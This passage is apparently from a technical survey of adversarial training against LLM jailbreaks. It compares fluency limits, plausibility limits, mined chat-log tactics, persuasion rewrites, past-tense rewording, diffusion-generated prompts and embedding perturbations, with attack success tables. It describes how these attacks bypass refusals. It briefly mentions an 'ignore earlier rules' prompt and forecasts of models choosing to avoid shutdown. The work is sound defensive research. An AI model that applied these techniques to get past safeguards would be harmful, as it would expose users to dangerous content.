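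The plain prompt succeeds 10% of the time and no prompt can succeed more than 100% of the time, so an alternative can improve the log success rate by at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3. With $\lambda=0.1$, the attacker will therefore never choose a prompt whose log-probability is more than 23 below the plain prompt's. If training then reduces the plain prompt's success rate to 0.1%, the possible gain rises to 6.9 and the permitted drop to 69. Unlike a fixed threshold, the penalty becomes more permissive as the model learns to resist fluent attacks. Some developers will want this, because the search moves on to stranger prompts once the natural ones stop working. However, the value of $\lambda$ alone doesn't determine the final constraint set.

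The penalty also has the side effect of favouring short prompts, because each extra token multiplies the prompt's probability by a number below 1, so longer prompts usually have a lower total probability. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical attack prompts of 17, 16 and 10 words, all of which the judge scored as almost certain successes. Their fluency scores were −83.1, −87.5 and −26.0. Dividing by the number of words reduces the gap from more than threefold to about twofold, so length explains part of the difference and odd phrasing explains the rest. Perplexity avoids most of this problem because it averages over tokens.

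Lee and colleagues found it difficult to balance the harm and fluency terms. If harm is weighted too heavily, the attacker drifts towards strange text that exploits the judge's mistakes, and if fluency is, it writes natural prompts that do no harm. After training, they therefore keep only the prompts that exceed a threshold on both scores and retrain the attacker on those.

An earlier version of the penalty, called a realism loss, comes from Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*. Their search doesn't choose definite tokens at first. It keeps a probability $q_t(v)$ for every token $v$ at each position $t$ in the prompt and adjusts these probabilities by gradients. The realism loss is

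$$-\sum_t\sum_v q_t(v)\,\log p_{\text{ref}}(v\mid \text{earlier tokens}),$$

which is high when the search favours tokens that the reference model considers unlikely at that point.

They tried this with six-token prompts against a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA. The average log-perplexity of the prompts fell from 11.18 to 7.94, a roughly 25-fold drop in perplexity. Prompts written by people scored 4.56. Two of the researchers rated the prompts' coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating rose only from 1.73 to 2.29. Many prompts still contained repeated words or words run together.

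More surprisingly, the attack became more successful. The share of prompts that were unique and got an unsafe answer rose from 12% to 62%, according to a separate classifier that read only the answers. Removing German tokens from the vocabulary accounted for part of the increase, but the rate still reached 44% with those tokens left in. A restriction can't improve the best possible attack, so the unrestricted search must have been performing poorly. Many of its prompts fooled only the classifier that guided it. That classifier counted 71% of the search's prompts as successes, while the separate one, reading the same prompts and answers, counted 33%. With the realism loss, the figures were 94% and 86%. A modest fluency limit can therefore be worth having even for a developer who expects attackers to send gibberish, because it keeps the search from exploiting some of the guiding classifier's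 errors.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, return to a hard limit for the same reason. They report that harm classifiers tend to give gibberish middling scores, around 0.2 to 0.3, and that an attacker in training can get stuck producing gibberish to earn them. In their view, the usual penalty solves this but has too large a drawback, because it pulls the attacker towards what the reference model would have written anyway. Their method averages the log-probabilities of the $k$ least likely tokens in a prompt and sets the attacker's reward to zero if this average is below a threshold. Prompts above the threshold keep their full reward, however unusual they are as a whole.

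Like a sliding window, this rule applies to the strangest part of a prompt, so an attacker gains little by adding fluent text around it. The complete method found 134 distinct attack prompts, compared with 17 for an earlier method of the same type, at a success rate of 92%. It also changed how the attacker learns, so the improvement can't be attributed to the hard limit alone.

Whether the search penalizes perplexity or rejects prompts above a threshold also affects how strong the attack is. When Jain and colleagues added perplexity to GCG's loss, the attack largely stopped working. Boreiko and colleagues instead had GCG discard candidates that failed the filter, and its average success rate fell only from 28% to 24%. The two studies also used different filters and models, so their results aren't directly comparable. But a penalty keeps pushing the search toward more fluent prompts even when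 the current one would pass the filter, while a threshold lets it optimize only for harm among the prompts that pass. Rejection is therefore the better choice for worst-case training against a known filter, because it matches the constraint an attacker would face.

### Whether a limit in training protects a deployment

Researchers give different reasons for keeping attack prompts natural. Lee and colleagues argue that simple filters can easily block unnatural prompts. Wichers and colleagues argue that human users are more likely to type realistic ones. The first reason holds only if the deployment has a filter, and the second only if attackers write like ordinary users. Otherwise an attacker can send a string outside the constraint set, and the guarantee doesn't cover such strings. Jain and colleagues note that attackers gain little from disguising a prompt that no person will check.

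Training on fluent prompts might still help against gibberish, though this isn't guaranteed. Wichers and colleagues provide a little evidence from a second version of LaMDA, which had ordinary safety training based on human ratings. A fluent attack succeeded on about 11% of attempts against the original model and 1% against the safer one. The protection partly carried over to two attacks without any fluency limit. The success rate of one fell from 42% to zero, and that of the other fell from 33% to 18%. The model was small, the prompts had only six tokens, and the training didn't use worst-case search, so these results don't show how far the effect extends.

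The best results for fluency-limited training also leave open whether it protects against arbitrary strings. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles et al., 2025) trains an attacker with a fluency penalty, fine-tunes the defended model to refuse the prompts the attacker finds, and then starts again with a fresh attacker. After five rounds, it uses the collected prompts for a final round of safety training. Averaged over four small models, the defended model resisted 99.7% of attacks, compared with 91.0% after training against a single attacker without the repeated rounds, and 39.6% without extra training. But all the test prompts came from language models that had learned to write attacks or had examples to imitate, and none came from a suffix search like GCG or PRS. The 99.7% is therefore good evidence of robustness only to the kinds of prompt that such attackers write.

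If the deployment has a filter, the training set should contain every attack that the filter lets through. A stricter limit in training than in the product leaves some of these attacks out. Suppose a developer trains with the 95% threshold, because it gives cleaner prompts, and deploys the 99.9% threshold, because users complain less. On undefended Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded on 62% of requests under the looser limit and no more than about 25% under the stricter one. Most of its successes under the deployed filter therefore used prompts that training would have excluded.

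The gap is probably wider for a developer who trains only on prose from an attacker model. The lenient filter blocks the worst gibberish, and the training covers readable requests, but jumbled common words pass the filter and don't resemble the training prompts. A safer plan is to include the deployed filter in a suffix search and add the suffixes that pass it to the training data. The developer can then skip the strangest strings but still has to train on some suffixes.

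The filter must also check all the text the model receives. If it checks the user's message but not an uploaded file or a web page, the attacker can put the suffix in the file or page. If people can use a version of the model without the filter, the developer should include suffixes the filter would block in that version's training.

Attackers who hide instructions in an email may keep the text fluent even when there is no filter, because the recipient might read it. This constraint is weaker in a long email, where the recipient may never scroll down to the instructions. It also differs from a perplexity threshold, because a reader would notice a jumble of common English words that could pass a threshold computed from a table of word pairs.

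## Limiting attacks to prompts plausible users would write

A developer can also limit $N(x)$ to prompts that people would actually send. This differs from a fluency limit because perplexity measures how closely a prompt resembles text in general, while plausibility depends on who uses the product and what they want from it. Someone typing on a phone in their second language might leave out punctuation and misspell words, and a programmer might paste in an error log. Such prompts can have high perplexity even though users send them often. A polished paragraph in which an attacker model gives five unrelated excuses for one request has low perplexity, but perhaps no user would write it.

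*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a paper on collecting jailbreaks from chat logs, uses perplexity to measure how natural attack prompts are. Against Vicuna 7B, its own prompts and PAIR's both averaged about 9, while GCG's suffixes averaged about 4,063. Perplexity separates prose from gibberish, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would write the prose. For example, one machine-written prompt in the paper tells the model to ignore its earlier rules, then asks, in code words, about prejudice against left-handed people. The prompt is grammatical, but a real user seems unlikely to write it.

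Two people almost never write the same 40 words, so a developer who includes only prompts that someone is likely to send word for word will exclude nearly everything. It makes more sense to ask whether people use the general approach, such as claiming to be a nurse or setting the request in a novel, and if they do, to include any wording of it.

### Hostile users and unlucky ones

A hostile user tries prompts until one works, drops those that fail and copies what worked for others. These prompts depend on the model, so the developer needs a sample from people reacting to its refusals. An ordinary user who gets a harmful answer wasn't looking for one and would have sent the same prompt to any model. For these users, the developer needs a sample of normal traffic, in which common prompts count for more than rare ones.

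*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that people may persuade a model without meaning to. For example, a person who explains their sad circumstances before asking a question is making an emotional appeal.

Training can help against hostile users without any visible effect on accidents. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports this result from an early project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model wrote the next sentence of short stories, and a small classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained it on the successful attempts.

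After training, contractors needed 44 minutes on average to find a failure by hand, up from 20. With a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, they needed 26 minutes, up from 13. But on 100,033 story snippets not designed as attacks, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after training. The miss rate before training was already so low that the test could hardly have shown an improvement. Developers would have learned almost nothing about accidents from the contractors' times, or about attackers from the random snippets.

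### Hiring people to attack

Human attackers are the most direct source of plausible prompts, since a person wrote each one. In the project by Ziegler and colleagues, contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the better-trained classifiers. One example against the final version implied that a character's father had died at some earlier time. When the researchers attacked the same models themselves, using different rules of thumb, they found more direct injuries. The project is old, and its classifier had only 304 million parameters, but the contractors' bias toward borderline cases probably still applies.

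A contractor succeeds with any submission that counts as a failure, however slight the harm, but an attacker who wants working malware has no use for an answer that barely breaks the rules. Training on contractors' prompts may therefore teach the model more about borderline violations than about its worst failures. Contractors working without the tool did take longer to find failures after training, and this is good evidence of progress because the 95% intervals don't overlap (16 to 24 minutes before training and 31 to 67 after). But these times measure how hard it is to find any failure, and a serious one may take more or less time.

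People are also slow at writing attacks. The first round produced only 1,492 training examples, so the researchers had GPT-3 paraphrase them and added the 12,514 paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. The paraphrases varied the wording but kept the contractors' ideas. The researchers also tried and failed to train a language model as an attacker, though later projects have done this routinely.

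### Mining chat logs

Chat logs record what people type when nobody has asked them to attack. The researchers behind *WildTeaming at Scale* used two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, in several steps:

1. They took single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the answer.
2. They sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept about 16,850 that got a harmful answer.
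3. They read about 200 of these by hand and defined 35 tactics.
4. GPT-4 then labelled the tactics in every prompt and proposed new ones, such as opening with a content warning or presenting the harm as a joke. After merging similar definitions, they had 5,688.
5. To build an attack, they drew a few tactics at random and had a language model rewrite a harmful request with them. Two classifiers removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or become low-risk.

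The first two steps exclude attacks that the moderation tool missed in both prompt and answer, and attacks that failed on Tulu2-7B, which might include ciphers that only a more capable model can read. The restriction to single turns also excludes attacks by users who build up to a request gradually.

The last step weakens the link with real users. The logs show that people use each tactic, but nobody may ever have combined the ones the program happens to draw, so the plausibility of a finished prompt depends on how the model combines them. This process produced the left-handedness prompt.

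The resulting public dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with answers. The prompts include direct harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless prompts that resemble each kind, included to limit over-refusal. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions and different parts of the dataset. The table gives attack success rates. Each model trained on safety data was also trained on the matching harmless prompts.

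| Safety data in training | Direct requests (HarmBench) | Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | Templates written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Training on direct requests did little against disguised ones, which is the usual argument for training on attacks. More surprisingly, the model trained only on disguised requests (third row) still answered a fifth of the direct ones, so a developer should keep the original request $x$ in the constraint set and train on it often. The 14.0% is a better guide to other attackers than the 1.7%, because its templates come from a separate collection, while the 1.7% comes from test prompts made in the same way as the training prompts.

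This was ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of attacks. In worst-case training, the developer would sample tactics again, test them against the updated model, and keep the combinations that worked.

### Listing persuasion techniques

A developer can start from a theory of how people persuade each other instead of collecting examples. Zeng and colleagues used research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to list 40 techniques under 13 broader strategies. The techniques include logical appeals, expert endorsement, flattery and false promises. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 to 230 examples to rewrite any harmful request with a named technique, and these rewrites make up the PAP attack.

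With up to ten attempts per request, PAP succeeded on over 92% of requests against Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An answer counted as a success only if the judge gave it the highest score on a five-point scale of harm. These models are from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence of how well PAP works now.

With a list like this, a developer can check whether training has covered all 40 techniques. But the research behind it is about people persuading other people, for example to stop smoking, and the method does not measure how often users try each technique on a chatbot. Zeng and colleagues also distinguish their work from role-play and fictional scenes, which they consider unlike normal human communication, but attackers have often used both. On JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks, the most popular entry on one day in June 2023 had ChatGPT play a version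 of itself in an invented developer mode.

The comparison in *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that the list is fairly narrow. GPT-4 found 118 distinct tactics in 398 PAP prompts and 510 in 666 jailbreak templates that people had written. The second sample is larger, but not by enough to explain the difference. Length may explain some of the difference, since a long template has room for more tactics.

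### Working backwards from a harmful answer

Distributional adversarial training (DAT), the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in February 2026, needs neither logs nor a list of tricks. It starts from a harmful answer $y$ and looks for prompts that could have led to it. If $q(x,y)$ is the probability in natural language of a prompt $x$ followed by an answer $y$, then

$$q(x\mid y)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,q(x)}{q(y)}.$$

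A prompt $x$ has a high $q(x\mid y)$ if people often write such text and it often leads to the answer $y$. The factor $q(x)$ should keep the prompts natural.

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can produce an answer to a prompt but not easily a prompt for an answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. It can hold the answer fixed and fill in the space before it. DAT uses such a model, LLaDA-8B, as follows:

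1. Take a harmful behaviour from HarmBench's training set, with the opening of an answer that complies.
2. Hold the answer fixed and have LLaDA generate 1,000 prompts for it.
3. Send each prompt to the model under training, have a judge score the replies, and keep the 16 prompts with the most harmful ones. For 100 behaviours, this gives 1,600 prompts.
4. In each training step, perturb the embeddings of a kept prompt and update the weights, much as continuous adversarial training (CAT) does.

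For Llama 3 8B, the perturbation takes 20 steps with no practical limit on distance. Hu and colleagues also trained a version on the generated prompts without perturbing them, and attacked both versions by scrambling words, changing capitals and swapping characters. With 1,000 garbled copies of each request, the attack broke the version trained without perturbations on 88% of requests and the version trained with them on none. The 88% figure greatly overstates the danger from bad spelling, because a user who makes a few typing errors doesn't send 1,000 copies. But the result shows that training on readable prompts alone can leave a model unprepared for messy ones.

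### The bound on the risk gap

Hu and colleagues prove a result about how well the generated prompts stand in for natural ones. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the model's average loss over natural prompts that lead to harmful answers, with the worst embedding perturbation applied to each prompt. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ be the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

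$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the diffusion model's prompts are from natural ones, whereas earlier it was the radius of an embedding ball. For each harmful answer, the distance between the two prompt distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of prompts. The fidelity assumption is that this distance, averaged over harmful answers, is at most $\varepsilon$.

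If $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is at most 1, so an average loss of 0.5 on generated prompts means an average loss of at most 1.5 on natural ones. If $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because any two numbers from $-5$ to 5 differ by at most 10.

Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, because that would require knowing the true distribution of prompts. The selection step also loosens the bound, because keeping 16 prompts in 1,000 moves all the probability onto about 1.6% of what the diffusion model would produce. Even if that model were perfect, the kept prompts would be at a distance of about 0.984 from natural ones, and with $M=5$ the bound would allow a gap of 9.84. So the theorem somewhat supports generating prompts this way, but hardly supports training only on the most harmful few.

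The bound also concerns an average over prompts, so if one natural prompt in 10,000 always breaks the model, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ barely changes, however small $\varepsilon$ is. In addition, LLaDA learned $q$ from general text, which may differ a good deal from what people type into a chat window.

### What the sampling experiments show

The experiments are better evidence for DAT than the theorem is. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with different numbers of generated prompts per behaviour, then attacked it with new prompts from the same kind of diffusion sampling. As the number rose from 1 to 16, the attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. The models complied with about 40% of XSTest's safe questions throughout, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more prompts in general.

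The test used different harmful behaviours from the training, so some of what the model learned carried over to new requests. However, the same method generated both sets of prompts. The fall to 22% shows that the model got better at resisting diffusion-generated prompts, but it may or may not resist prompts that users would write. The paper's main results give 32% for DAT on Llama 3 8B under this attack, so small differences between the reported rates deserve little weight.

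Training on the 16 highest-scoring prompts gave 78% robustness, compared with 39% for the 16 lowest-scoring, and even a single high-scoring prompt per behaviour gave 46%. Hu and colleagues call these high-likelihood and low-likelihood samples, where likelihood means the chance that a prompt gets the harmful answer, not the chance that a user sends it. The results are therefore not evidence that plausible prompts make better training data than implausible ones that work equally well.

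### Simple rewordings that narrow training misses

The best argument for a plausibility limit is that models trained on elaborate attacks can fail on simple ones. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past, with up to 20 rewordings per request. They repeated the test with the future tense and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

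| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Allowing 20 attempts accounts for part of the increase, but a single past-tense question worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. Under a stricter judge, the success rate for 20 attempts was 65% instead of 88%. Some of the answers may also have had little practical use, a problem Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed in answers from OpenAI's first reasoning models.

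R2D2, the most telling case, had been trained on suffixes and resisted most of them, yet nearly every request got through in the past tense. The pattern was similar for GPT-4o, where suffixes prepared on another model worked on only 1% of requests and past-tense questions worked on 65%, according to the same judge. Many people ask how something was done in the past, including some students with no bad intentions. A developer who searched only for suffixes would have missed a prompt that both hostile and ordinary users could send.

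The failure was easy to fix once it was known, so the hard part is thinking of the rewording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and at 5% it fell to zero, though refusals of borderline harmless questions rose from 3% to 22%. All of these chat models date from 2024 or earlier, but *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that past-tense rewording still works on image generators.

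The evidence on translation is less clear. Hu and colleagues cite translation into less common languages as a failure of the same type, but they did not test DAT on translated or past-tense requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that refusal training usually carries over to other languages. Both claims could be true if it carries over to languages the model knows well but not to rarer ones, so a developer would have to test the languages its users speak.

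Another reason to limit attacks to plausible prompts is that it saves training steps for prompts users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that an optimised search can find failures too rare to come up in practice. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) leaves out optimised attacks for related reasons, saying that they are costly, require expertise and are less common. It takes this claim from earlier work and doesn't measure it.

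### Attackers' habits change

An attacker who runs an automated search doesn't care whether the resulting prompt looks like something a person would write. If a service accepts any text, a developer who trains only against plausible prompts is therefore making an assumption about how people will attack, and their methods can change after training.

Piet and colleagues measured such a change by collecting 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 and training a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own labels kept the miss rate at about 0.3%, so most new jailbreaks must have resembled earlier ones.

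These figures concern a separate detector, and a safety-trained chat model might become outdated faster or more slowly. Part of the timeline is also simulated. Piet and colleagues sampled jailbreaks from the JailbreakChat website for each day in proportion to users' votes, which reflect popularity but not how often people used each jailbreak. Still, a miss rate that grows more than twentyfold in nine months is a problem for any constraint set based on old logs. Weekly retraining is also much more practical for a small detector than for a large language model, whose safety training, Piet and colleagues say, is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

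Attacks change over time, and successful training speeds this up. If a model learns to refuse harmful requests framed as scenes from a novel, attackers will stop using that framing, and the developer's logs will no longer match the prompts they send. The logs used in *WildTeaming at Scale* contain what people tried on the chatbots available at the time, so a developer also needs fresh samples from people attacking the new model.

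### Rare prompts in a large deployment

Even if users never changed, a sample of their prompts would miss the rare ones. Jones and colleagues study this problem using a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows some harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and a tester who tries it once will probably record it as safe.

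Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which indicates how dangerous the worst of $n$ prompts will be. In their experiments, $-\log Q(n)$ often fell roughly as a power of $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplied $-\log Q(n)$ by about the same factor. They fit this relation to the ten most dangerous prompts in a test and extrapolate it to larger numbers of prompts.

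For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of about 0.04% and the worst of a million about 0.3%, both far higher than that of any prompt in the original test.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used about 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Of these misuse forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the right answer. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

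Rare failures also add up when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) makes a similar point about recent models, where even a small attack success rate regularly produces harmful answers across millions of interactions a day.

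The method especially suits accidental failures. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, without trying to provoke bad behaviour. They forecast how likely the worst instructions were to make the model choose an option such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and the model might act differently in real use.

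The forecasts are less reliable for hostile users because they assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. A forecast based on known jailbreaks can estimate how bad the worst of many similar ones will be, but it can't predict new kinds of jailbreak.

The plausibility cut-off should depend on the size of the service and the severity of the harm. Suppose a service answers a billion prompts a day, one prompt in 100 million uses a certain trick to ask for something harmful, and the trick works 5% of the time. The service then gives one harmful answer every two days on average. If the answer is an insulting poem, the developer can reasonably leave the trick out of training. If it is a usable weapon design, the developer should train against the trick, but a log of a million conversations has only about a 1%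 chance of containing it. The developer would have to search for it deliberately, using human attackers or automated methods.

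## What each constraint set protects against, and how sets are combined

Real models can be as lopsided as the invented models A and B, each of which resisted one family of attacks and failed against the other. *MIXAT* compares versions of Zephyr 7B trained on different constraint sets. The table shows attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests. PAP, TAP and PAIR reword the request, AutoDAN and the human-written templates wrap text around it, and GCG adds a suffix found by search.

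| Trained on | Direct request | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | GCG | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85% | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 90% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 7.5% | 65% | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 45% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Persuasive rephrasings (PAP-AT) | 17.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 55% | 77.5% |
| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | 2.5% | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

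R2D2 resisted every suffix, but persuasive rephrasings broke it on 26 of the 40 requests. Rephrasings broke PAP-AT, which trains on them, on only one request, but suffixes broke it on 22. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet both models have the same at-least-one ASR, so a developer who looked only at that column would think they were equally good for any deployment.

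The CAT figures are less certain because they varied when the testers generated new attacks against the same model. In three runs, PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, and the at-least-one ASR ranged from 40% to 70%. GCG stayed between 5% and 7.5%, while PAP and TAP never fell below 22.5%. CAT therefore protects better against suffixes than against most rephrasings, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

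Training on a constraint set doesn't always protect against attacks from that set. On Qwen2.5-32B, rephrasing training lowered PAP's success rate only from 60% to 35%, and AutoDAN's rose from 17.5% to 55%. Embedding training on the same model lowered PAP's success rate to 27.5%.

### Natural prompts and small perturbations

Hu and colleagues found a similar split between natural prompts and embedding perturbations. They tested Llama 3 8B on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another test suite. The "random variations" are garbled copies of a request, and the "diffusion prompts" come from the same kind of sampling DAT uses in training.

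| Trained on | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Repeated direct request | Diffusion prompts | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Both together (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Training on either ingredient alone left an at-least-one ASR of 88%, because each model had one large weakness. Training on both largely removed these weaknesses. DAT did nine points worse on diffusion prompts than the model trained on those prompts alone, but with 100 requests that gap could be chance.

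The columns can't be compared with each other because the attacks get different numbers of attempts. PAIR refines its prompt over 20 steps, while the diffusion attack sends 1,024 prompts per request. If each of those prompts had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 87% of requests. With only 20 such prompts, the figure would be 4%. CAT's 88% therefore means that working prompts exist for most requests, though they may be rare.

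Attacks that seemed harmless can also succeed when the search is stronger. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) retested the DAT models with its own version of PAIR. This version succeeded on 38% of requests against the Llama model, up from 8%, and on 35% against a Qwen2.5-14B model, where PAIR had previously never succeeded. It was also stronger against undefended models. DAT's at-least-one ASR rose from 36% to 47% on Llama and from 18% to 44% on Qwen, so DAT covers rephrasings less well than the first results suggested.

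### Why protection carries over in some directions

CAT did best against attacks that keep the request's words. GCG, AutoDAN and the human templates include the request word for word, and the random variations garble it without replacing it. Each of these four succeeded on at most 5% of requests in the two tables. PAP, TAP, PAIR and the diffusion prompts use new words, and each succeeded more often. This makes sense if CAT mainly teaches the model to refuse anything close to the original wording, since its constraint set is a ball around the original request.

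Training on rephrasings shows roughly the opposite pattern. PAP-AT is never trained on the plain request, and it does worst against suffixes and human templates, which contain that request. It even answered more of the direct requests than the other two trained models did. AutoDAN is an exception, because it keeps the original wording but rarely worked against PAP-AT.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and R2D2 doesn't fit it. Its training prompts contain the request word for word, yet human templates broke it far more often than PAIR did. R2D2's resistance to PAIR may also be narrower than it looks, since on 40 of XSTest's unsafe questions, PAIR succeeded 87.5% of the time against R2D2 and 90% against the undefended model. A developer could test the explanation by putting the original and reworded versions of each request in the same template.

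The two research teams offer their own explanations. Hu and colleagues distinguish model-specific prompts, which exploit a weakness in one model, from data-specific prompts, which are followed by harmful answers in natural text and so tend to work on many models. They tested part of this idea and found that diffusion prompts that worked on Llama 3 8B transferred to five other models much better than suffixes or random variations did.

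They then suggest that this distinction explains why mixed adversarial training, the method proposed in *MIXAT*, fails against diffusion prompts. A released Llama 3 8B model trained this way, with some suffixes included, had an at-least-one ASR of 15% in its developers' tests. Diffusion prompts broke it on 77% of requests. Hu and colleagues say its training relied on model-specific attacks such as GCG, but only 10% of its training samples used suffixes, while 45% used persuasive rephrasings, which are natural text that doesn't depend on the model under attack. The large number of attempts, or a difference in style between the rephrasings and the diffusion prompts, could explain the failure equally well. DAT also had an advantage because it trained on prompts from the same generator as the test. Separating these explanations would require training on natural prompts from another source and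 testing on diffusion prompts.

*MIXAT* argues that perturbing a rephrased request reaches parts of the space of possible attacks that neither perturbing nor rephrasing reaches alone. In its comparison of the embeddings of six versions of one request, the perturbed rephrasing was the least similar to the original and closer overall to the suffix versions. Because the comparison covers only one request, it illustrates the claim but doesn't establish it.

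### What differed besides the constraint set

These models differ in their training setups as well as their constraint sets. R2D2's developers used their own data and loss and updated all the weights, while CAT and PAP-AT train a small set of added weights. CAT took 760 training steps and PAP-AT took 300. For Llama, Hu and colleagues list twice the learning rate and batch size for CAT as for DAT, and they give ordinary usefulness less weight in CAT's loss than in DAT's.

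*MIXAT* largely avoids this problem in one comparison, where it trains Zephyr 7B for the shorter schedule with embedding perturbations alone. Suffixes then succeeded on 12.5% of requests, compared with 55% for PAP-AT, and persuasive rephrasings succeeded on 47.5%, compared with 2.5% for PAP-AT. The constraint set therefore explains much of the difference between those two models, although the evidence for R2D2 is weaker.

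All the models are small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable table for a leading commercial model. The samples of requests are also small. With mixed training, five of the seven tests in the first table (direct requests and the four attacks other than human templates and GCG) succeeded on none of the 40 requests, but the same five tests succeeded on 6.7% of all 240 non-copyright requests in HarmBench's test set. Most of the models in that study ran compressed to 4 bits. When the testers trained and ran Zephyr at full precision, the at-least-one ASR rose from 67.5% to 90% for CAT and from 15% to 22.5% for mixed training.

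### Joining two sets

A developer who wants protection against both rephrasings and embedding perturbations can combine the sets in two ways:

$$R(x)\cup B(x,\varepsilon)\qquad\text{or}\qquad R(x)+B(0,\varepsilon)=\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

With the union, the attacker may either rephrase the request or perturb its embeddings. With the sum, the attacker may do both, because there is an embedding ball around every rephrasing. If a program writes 40 rephrasings of a request, the union contains one ball and 40 points, while the sum contains 40 balls. If the original request counts as one of its own rephrasings, the sum contains everything in the union, so a model that is safe everywhere in the sum is also safe everywhere in the union.

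In practice, a mixing share $\alpha$ decides how often training uses a rephrasing. Let $x'$ be a randomly chosen rephrasing. The two methods then train on these average losses:

$$\text{union:}\quad(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta)+\alpha\,L(x')$$

$$\text{sum:}\quad(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta)+\alpha\max_{\delta}L(x'+\delta)$$

Both methods perturb plain requests in the same way, but only the sum also perturbs the rephrasings. Neither takes the worst case over the two kinds of prompt. Suppose the loss is 4 on perturbed plain requests and 1 on rephrasings, with $\alpha=0.5$. An update that changes these losses to 4.5 and 0 lowers the average from 2.5 to 2.25, so training would accept it even though the worst-case loss rises from 4 to 4.5. A developer who cares about the worst case should therefore track the two losses separately during training.

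On Zephyr 7B with $\alpha=0.5$, the at-least-one ASR was 22.5% for the union and 15% for the sum. The running text of *MIXAT* gives 12.5% for the sum, probably because it refers to a run without direct requests or human templates, which has the same figure in a separate table of repeated tests. With either figure, the union and the sum differ by only three or four requests.

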